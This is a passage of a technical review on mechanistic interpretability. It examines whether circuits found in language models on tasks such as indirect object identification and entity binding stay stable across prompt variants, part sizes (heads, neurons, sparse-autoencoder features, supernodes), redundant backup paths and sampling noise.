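Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt fails on another, which differences in edges or signals do not show. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, sentence structure or subject matter. The IOI variants included sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, using EAP-IG and the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants.

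The circuit from variant i fails to transfer to variant j if it does clearly worse there than variant j's own circuit. With f(C, D) as the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

To decide what counts as clearly worse, Rai and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's faithfulness varied by chance. The median allowance was 0.056. They compared variants only if they differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

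| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, but results differed between tasks. Every sequence-completion circuit transferred to the other variants, so changing the prompts doesn't necessarily require a new circuit.

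The clearest failures came from replacing the names in IOI with letters. In all three models, circuits failed to transfer in either direction. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but some of these failures are slight. In three of the pairs, one of the two failing circuits still had a faithfulness above 0.9. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third. This counts as a failure because the third box's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1.

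The allowance for chance also covers only the choice of test prompts, but a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it too. When Rai and colleagues found circuits from two separate halves of the same variant, the circuits' Jaccard index was only 0.58. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the index ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. A better allowance would include how much faithfulness changes when researchers repeat the search on new prompts from the same variant.

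### What a one-way transfer can mean

Almost two thirds of the pairs transferred in only one direction. In Llama, for example, one pair consisted of ordinary IOI sentences, which name two people, and longer ones that name three people, two of whom give something to the third. The three-person circuit scored 0.98 on two-person sentences, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person sentences, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit.

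Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations. The mechanism for three people may contain the whole mechanism for two, plus extra parts that handle the third name. In that case, the larger circuit could serve as a static circuit for both variants. Alternatively, the model may use two different mechanisms that partly overlap.

The experiment with mixed tasks makes the second explanation more plausible, because circuits of this size can contain many edges that their own task doesn't need. The three-person circuit might include enough of a separate two-person mechanism to work on both variants. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could keep only the edges that the two circuits have in common and test them on two-person sentences. If those edges still work, the circuits share the mechanism for these sentences; otherwise, the three-person circuit was handling them in some other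 way.

A one-way result can also arise because the test compares each circuit with the variant's own circuit, which may itself score poorly. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' circuit for IOI sentences with the correct name first scored just 0.59 on those sentences. The circuit for the opposite order scored 0.55 on them, only 0.04 lower, but neither circuit explains them well. The gap was much larger on sentences with the opposite order, where the first circuit scored 0.52 and the second scored 0.85.

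The test also doesn't penalise circuits that score higher than the full model. In Qwen, the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first, where the first box's own circuit scored 0.80. The test counts the second result as a successful transfer, although a score of 1.22 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Nainani and colleagues' results show how such a score can arise when ablation removes information that works against the right answer.

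Two variants may use different mechanisms even if their circuits transfer in both directions. Such transfer shows only that each circuit contains enough parts to handle both variants, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding did for its two tasks. Edge overlap doesn't show whether variants share a mechanism either, since the median Jaccard index was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and one way (0.55).

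### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

If one dataset can contain several mechanisms, researchers could sort the examples into groups and look for a circuit in each. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Like standard methods, theirs scores every edge on each example, but it groups the examples before averaging the scores. To form the groups, it finds the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of each example's total score, compresses each set into 20 numbers, and applies k-means, a standard clustering method. It then averages the scores within each group to find that group's circuit.

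On mixtures of different tasks, every group in all three models contained examples from only one task, although the method had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, it made four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. The circuits for the IOI groups were faithful on IOI, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all of the sequence-completion prompts. The reverse was true for the sequence-completion groups. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the same examples at random. Each random group contained both tasks, and its circuit was faithful on both, as in the original experiment with mixtures.

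The results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method put 100% of the IOI examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples into groups dominated by one variant. Random assignment would give about 50%. Different circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker division. Random groups produced a division in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than a random split.

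Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many groups the method should make within a task. When the method set the number automatically, it typically made about ten groups for sets of two or three variants. The results therefore show what the method can find when researchers already know the number of variants, which they usually wouldn't for a new dataset.

Not every visible difference between prompts affected the grouping. In Qwen, entity-binding prompts were spread equally across the groups whether they separated the boxes with commas or full stops. The method split GPT-2 small's IOI sentences roughly by name order, as Franco and colleagues had found with a different way of tracing circuits. This agreement makes it more likely that the split reflects something about GPT-2 small and is not a product of one method. In Qwen and Llama, by contrast, sentences with either name order shared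 a group.

If each group of examples has its own circuit, we still need a rule for deciding which circuit applies to a new prompt. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the order of the names might be enough, and a person could check that without running the model. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording matched the circuits closely enough to serve as a rule.

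## Does stability depend on the size of the parts being tracked?

Researchers can describe a circuit in terms of attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features, and this choice can determine whether they find one circuit or many. Each MLP block in Gemma-2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose every prompt of a task uses 100 of them, but a different 100 each time. A researcher could accurately report that the same block recurs on every prompt and that almost none of its active neurons do.

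### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the size of the tracked parts matters in five open Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and the harder ARC Challenge.

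For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, C. The task circuit, S, contains the parts that appear in at least half of these per-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that also belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a per-prompt circuit has 20 parts and 15 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 75%. The median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% when the parts were components (heads and whole MLP blocks) and 3.9% when they were MLP neurons. Neurons were also far less consistent at every other circuit size that Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30% of the model.

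The figure for components is high partly because the models have so few MLP blocks. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% of its components is about 24. On addition, nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 must share at least 22, so reuse would be high whichever blocks mattered most. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuits contained all 28 MLP blocks.

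The figure for neurons may exaggerate the instability. If three neurons do the same job and each does it on a third of the prompts, none of them reaches the 50% threshold, even though the three together cover every prompt. Each prompt's circuit also contains about 24,000 neurons, the top 10% of those in Gemma-2 2B, and many of them probably have such small effects that their ranking is mostly noise.

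Some tasks seem to have a fixed circuit of neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one for subject-verb agreement with only 18 neurons and one attention head. Some neurons strengthen the signal for singular or plural at the subject. The head carries this signal to the position where the model predicts the verb, and other neurons there promote or oppose the matching verb form. Agreement may suit a small fixed circuit because the choice is always between singular and plural.

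### Stable parts that serve every task

A set of parts that recurs on every addition problem tells us little about addition if it also recurs on everything else. To test for this, Li and Subramani removed circuits by zero ablation. For each task, they compared the loss of accuracy from removing its own circuit with the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. They call the difference the specificity gap. They also repeated the experiments with relevance patching (RelP), another method that scores parts from gradients:

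| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. With EAP-IG, removing another task's component circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Mean ablation gave similar results.

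The component circuits lack specificity because they overlap so much. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the marker that begins the text. The neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

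Each pattern has an exception. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks, so addition does have components of its own. Removing the neurons that recurred across IOI prompts did not affect accuracy on IOI.

These results weaken the common argument that two tasks use the same algorithm if their circuits overlap. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 finding by Merullo and colleagues that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads, which suggested a shared algorithm. But if component circuits overlap even between addition and science questions, the shared components may only be ones that every task needs. This objection is weaker for heads, because most of the overlap that Li and Subramani found was in MLP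 blocks.

The scoring method changed the component circuits more than the task did. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for different tasks under EAP-IG. One reason may be that RelP holds attention patterns fixed when it calculates gradients, so a component's score leaves out its effect on where heads attend. A researcher who used only EAP-IG could easily mistake the parts it tends to rank highly for a stable mechanism in the model.

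### Features recur little more than neurons

Sparse autoencoder features, which are each supposed to represent something meaningful, were reused more than neurons but far less than components in Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma-2 2B. The autoencoders had about 426,000 features in total. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and had about a tenth as many parts. These results are preliminary because they come from one model and one family of autoencoders.

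On IOI, the recurring features did not determine the answer. Removing the 256 features found in at least half of the per-prompt circuits left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, but each prompt's own circuit had over 1,000 features, so removing it would probably do more damage than removing 256 features in any case.

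Attribution graphs have the same problem. The Anthropic researchers who developed them wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A single feature for promoting this word would be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also seemed to become narrower as the dictionary (the full set of features that a transcoder learns) grew.

Narrow features can also take over some of the inputs a more general one would otherwise respond to, which can leave the general feature covering only "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". The graphs for prompts about Chicago and New York would then have different nodes, even if the model processed both cities the same way.

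But dictionary size doesn't fully explain why features recur so little. When Li and Subramani used autoencoders with four times as many features, reuse stayed about the same on two of the three tasks they checked and fell slightly on the third, addition.

### Grouping features into supernodes

To make graphs easier to read and compare, researchers merge related features into a supernode and treat it as a single node. In a graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, all the features for Texas could form one supernode between those for Dallas and Austin. Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours, so researchers have automated it.

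Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by their responses to a few extra prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes about five short probe prompts on the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature is most active in each of them and then applies fixed rules:

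- A feature that consistently peaks on the same word represents that word.
- A feature that peaks on several related words represents a concept.
- A feature that is active across much of the prompt represents a relationship.
- A later-layer feature that peaks on small words such as "is" or "the", near a particular content word, promotes that content word.

The method then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode. One feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt, as a feature for the verb would. In the probe prompts, it also peaked on "the" and "as", and Birardi and Paulo concluded that it promotes the word "capital". The method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

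To test the supernodes, they tried to change Gemma-2 2B's answer from one state's capital to another's. They suppressed the first state's supernodes and amplified the second's, without freezing attention. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Using random features instead, matched in number and layer, worked for 0.7% of pairs, and using the features with the most influence in the graph worked for 4.2%.

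The 72.8% is a best case because it uses, for each pair, the best of seven supernode combinations and a strength tuned to that pair. The best single combination at a standard strength worked for 43.6%, still far above the controls. Results varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic supernodes with human ones only for the Dallas graph. They tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin, and succeeded for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the human ones. When they shuffled the labels on the human-chosen features, they succeeded for none, so it matters which features are grouped together. However, they amplified an average of only four features per attempt with the human supernodes, compared with about 97 with the automatic ones, so many members of the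 automatic supernodes may contribute little.

A simpler method is to give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to sort the features into groups, called supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for Gemma-2 2B. They found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely.

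They also asked a language model to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a supernode. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic supernodes about as large as the human ones, 66.6% for human supernodes and 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the automatic supernodes, because the method formed them from the same kind of descriptions. When the model instead had to identify passages that activated a supernode's features, automatic and human supernodes scored almost the same.

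### A recurring core and a varying edge

Researchers can look for a few features that recur and treat the rest as variation, instead of merging features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for four concepts in Gemma-2 2B: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the model's residual stream, then built attribution graphs that explain a classifier's score rather than the model's next word. They call this method concept-targeted attribution.

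The graphs for 100 prompts varied, but the features that best predicted a classifier's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues describe this as many circuits that share one core. The pattern was strongest for toxicity and sentiment and weaker for reasoning.

A feature can easily appear in more graphs than a random one, because most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. If a random feature appeared in 3% of the graphs, one that appeared six times as often would still be missing from 82% of them. The selection also favours common features, since rarely active ones can't predict much of the variation in scores.

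Even a feature that is nearly always present may not determine the answer. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but responded almost equally to positive and negative text. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the type of text rather than the sentiment. Like the template features in IOI, it may recur because the prompts share a subject or format.

Their ablations do show that some features in the graphs matter. Removing the features that appeared in the toxicity graphs but not in ordinary next-word graphs lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. But they removed all of these features together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the recurring ones contribute.

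Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, looked for a core by adding one word to the end of a question. The word was polite, insulting, or random, such as "banana". In Gemma-2 2B, random words reduced accuracy from 24.4% to 15.7%, so an irrelevant word can change the answer. However, the models could reply with only one token in this test. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

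They then built attribution graphs for three small open models and measured how much each feature's activation varied with the added word. They called the quarter of features that varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". On ARC Easy, adding a word raised the average activation of variant features by 108–163% and lowered that of core features by 32–42%, though most of the declines were not statistically significant.

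The contrast is partly circular, because Shimgekar and colleagues used activation to define the two groups. Each feature's influence on the output is a fairer test, because they did not use it to select the features. On average, influence changed by 40.1% for core features, 44.6% for random ones and 49.2% for variant ones. On MMLU, however, it changed less for variant features than for core ones, so these results are weak evidence for a separate core. Some of the variation is also unsurprising, since the most active feature on a changed prompt often represented the added word, such as "banana".

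### Does grouping find a shared mechanism or create one?

Merging parts makes them look more stable, whether or not they belong together. Suppose ten unrelated features are each active on a random 20% of prompts. At least one of them will be active on 89% of prompts, so a supernode containing all ten would seem to recur. Treated as one part, the whole model would recur on every prompt of every task and explain nothing. Evidence that a supernode's members share a mechanism therefore has to come from a test that was not used to form the group, rather than from the supernode's recurrence.

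Birardi and Paulo's swaps are such a test, and their success is good evidence that the supernodes capture something the model uses. But a swap changes many features at once, so it doesn't show that they all do the same job. The four roles are also partly a choice, and Birardi and Paulo describe them as a deliberate simplification. When they clustered about 8,000 features by their responses to the probe prompts, the best number of groups was between 8 and 13, depending on the method, so the data don't point to exactly four roles. The boundaries between the roles are fairly stable, though, since moving the rules' thresholds by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the labels.

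Grouping by description is riskier, because features with similar descriptions can have different effects. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, gives an example of two features that both seem to represent "green". TWERA, which scales virtual weights by how often features are active together, shows that they connect to completely different later features. One leads to features for numerical colour codes on web pages, and the other to features for colour names in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". A single "green" supernode would recur on more prompts than either feature, but it would merge two separate paths.

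How much to merge also depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. One supernode for Texas is enough to show that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. But when the model adds two numbers, separate paths carry the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, so a single supernode for "numbers" would hide the main structure of the computation. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method sorts features without using their layer, their position in the prompt or the connections between them.

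## When do different circuits carry out the same computation?

Two circuits that share few edges can carry out the same computation. This can happen when a model has several ways to get the same information to the same place and the circuit search keeps only one.

### Spare paths and backups

Suppose a unit needs only one of two inputs, A and B, and both are on for every prompt in a task. Removing either one alone then changes nothing. ACDC, a common search method, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. It deletes whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other. Searches that test A and B in different orders therefore return different edges, although the model did the same thing each time.

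Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed that ACDC can find different circuits when it visits the attention heads within each layer in a different order. When they changed only this order in GPT-2 small, the resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Other backup components become important only after part of the model is ablated, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole layers, where ablating one attention layer made another compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. When a head in one of the later layers was ablated, the rest of the model often made up for part of its missing effect. This compensation makes the ablated component look less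 important than it is, so a circuit search may leave it out.

Some circuits may have no backup that carries out the same computation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models process animacy, removed the circuit it had found and repeated the search on the remaining edges. The second search found no strong, compact backup, but it could have missed one spread over many edges.

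Different parts can also have the same effect without being spare copies of each other. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The same method changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of these, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer alone.

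But the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so many of them were probably each shifting the output slightly in the same direction. Separate groups that each changed the answer were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, because a few small shifts were then enough to change it, whichever neurons they came from.

### Many circuits that pass the same test

In a very small network, we can count the circuits that reproduce the network's answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations.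 The total number of interpreted circuits grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

These totals can count the same algorithm more than once, because Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of the explanations did propose different algorithms. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR by matching their intermediate steps to units and changing those units, and both passed perfectly in the same network. XOR makes this easy because it has only four input combinations, so many algorithms give the same answers. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, fewer explanations fitted.

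Chen and colleagues found similar variety in GPT-2 small by searching for IOI circuits with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test sentence when all other edges were set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04, which is close to chance. In a series of 20 searches, the circuits averaged above 99% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

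Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits coexist during normal operation and each support the task independently, but their results cast doubt on the independence. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. So the second circuit either needs some of the 96 shared edges or works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

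The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to match. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.34. When the circuit only had to get the task right, the lowest index was 0.06.

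They even found a three-edge circuit that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one late attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit leaves out everything that directs the head's attention, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If this is right, the circuit solves IOI by a crude count of names, without the duplicate token and S-inhibition steps of the full model, even though the two agree on most answers.

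### How much circuits vary by chance

Circuits also differ between samples of the same kind of prompt, so any comparison between two kinds of prompt has to allow for this variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts of one task. When they calculated the scores exactly, by ablating each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

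Averaging reduces this noise but does not remove it. If an edge's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts is still uncertain by about 0.1. Two edges whose true means differ by 0.05 can therefore easily swap places in the ranking. If the cut-off for including edges falls between them, the swap changes the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80, so two phrasings can produce more similar circuits than two samples of one phrasing. However, some of the circuits were poor explanations of the model. The IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so differences between them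 are weak evidence about whether faithful circuits would differ.

Unstable results also don't prove that the model has several circuits. With more data or better scores, the search might converge on one, whereas no amount of data could distinguish between circuits that pass every test equally well.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced part of the noise with better scores. EAP-IG moves the input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. It averages an edge's gradient over the steps and multiplies the result by the total change in the edge's activation. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

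$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(x_k)\,\big(a(x_{k+1}) - a(x_k)\big)$$

Here m is the measure of behaviour and a is the activation. Suppose the activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays constant in the second, where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives a score of 2, which is the edge's actual contribution. EAP-IG gives 1, because it weights the two gradients equally. On new samples from the same sentence template, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, or more.

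For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for single prompts still split the templates into two groups that shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses redundant algorithms and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. Their main evidence is the low overlap, which can't distinguish two algorithms from two implementations of the same one. They have better evidence from only one case, in which patching a circuit from one prompt into another pushed the verb prediction in the wrong direction.

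### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in what they compute. They used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and should then predict the target. The rule is always the same, so they could change the words without changing the task.

They sorted words by frequency in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, and formed four bands of 703 lowercase words with matched lengths. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three separate samples from each condition for each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

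Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. To find out whether this mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. If those extra edges were specialised, they should mainly help on their own band. The last two columns show how much they raised accuracy, in percentage points:

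| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The "band-specific" edges helped almost as much on the other bands. Adding the same number of random edges gained at most 3 points. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches on their band, so most were probably there by chance.

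The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This larger set excludes edges found in only one or two conditions, so its success is good evidence that the conditions share a mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. Models with more than 70 million parameters then predicted the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

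This result is informative because the swap changed the answer in the expected way. A swap that changes nothing would be much weaker evidence. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, and by a similar amount on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, so the similar drop on new questions did not show that they identified the capital.

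The swaps between bands are also limited as evidence, because they worked best in or near the last layers, where the model has already found the target. Two different mechanisms could pass this test if they stored the answer in the same form. The swaps therefore show that the bands share a format for the answer, but the evidence that they find it the same way comes mainly from the edges.

A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Edges specific to one band helped 94–99% as much on other bands as on their own. The edges that appeared in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

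### Could the tests have missed a difference?

To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table. Ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. The researchers ran these ablations before searching for circuits, so they already knew that the two rules used different parts of the model.

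The tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits from different rules. A circuit found on one rule was 99.9% accurate on new samples for that rule and 58% accurate on the other rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The two rules differ strongly and the models are very small, so these results don't show that the tests would detect a subtler difference in a language model.

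For the frequency bands, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could have missed smaller effects. It did find that band-specific edges helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remaining advantage to their ablation method, which replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt. The advantage disappeared with zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation damaged the circuits so badly that the extra edges gained at most 0.4 points on any band, which left almost no room for an advantage. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger, at 5 to 7 points, so slight specialisation is still possible.

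Circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. This is probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. On subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones in four of the five models.

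Whether a test can reveal such differences depends on which edges it keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a circuit contains only the edge from head A to head B, this looser test also keeps the edges from A to every other later component, even though the search rejected them. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping only the edges common to all five conditions gave a score of about 12%. Keeping all outgoing edges raised the score by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. Two circuits with the same components but different edges can become almost identical under this test, so it can't show whether their differences matter.

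### Why IOI can still have several mechanisms

These results need not conflict with the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found in IOI, because the two studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the layout, so the same copying rule worked on every prompt. The IOI families differ in name order or wording, and those differences can change which clues help identify the answer.

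The studies also examined different levels of detail. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so it could not find circuits that use the same edge at different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't fully test for such circuits or examine the features inside each component. A transfer test that keeps whole edges could therefore miss a difference in signals, like the one between the IOI families in GPT-2 small.

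However, some circuits for a single name order may be shortcuts, because a narrower set of prompts rules out fewer wrong explanations. When Chen and colleagues excluded their three edges from the search, they found good IOI circuits for each name order separately and none with more than 80% accuracy on both orders together. But if the correct name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name, even if the full model compares the names.

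### What would show a real difference

To show that two kinds of prompt rely on different parts of a model, researchers can test whether removing some parts hurts performance only on the first kind and removing others hurts it only on the second, as with heads and MLPs in the two-rule task. If performance drops on only one kind, that kind could just be harder or need an extra step. Backup paths can take over when one path is removed, so researchers may have to remove several at once.

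Transfer should also fail in both directions when the test keeps only the selected edges, and it should fail by more than it does between circuits found by repeated searches on one kind of prompt. Successful transfer doesn't prove that the mechanism is shared, as Rai and colleagues showed with mixed tasks.

Damage that affects only one kind of prompt doesn't prove that the computations differ, because a model could use a separate copy of the same circuit for each kind. To tell two rules apart, researchers need inputs on which the rules predict different answers, like the IOI inputs that Wang and colleagues built to separate a name from its position. They can also move an intermediate signal from one kind of prompt to the other. If the model follows the same steps for both, the signal should have the same effect, and the model should produce the answer that the shared rule predicts.

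## Does the brain's functional connectivity change from moment to moment?

Two searches for a circuit can return different edges even when the model works the same way on both sets of prompts. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they measure how activity in different brain areas is related. Their measurements change from one minute to the next, and for more than a decade they have disagreed about whether the brain is reorganising itself or the changes are mostly due to chance.

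### Measuring connectivity with a slow signal

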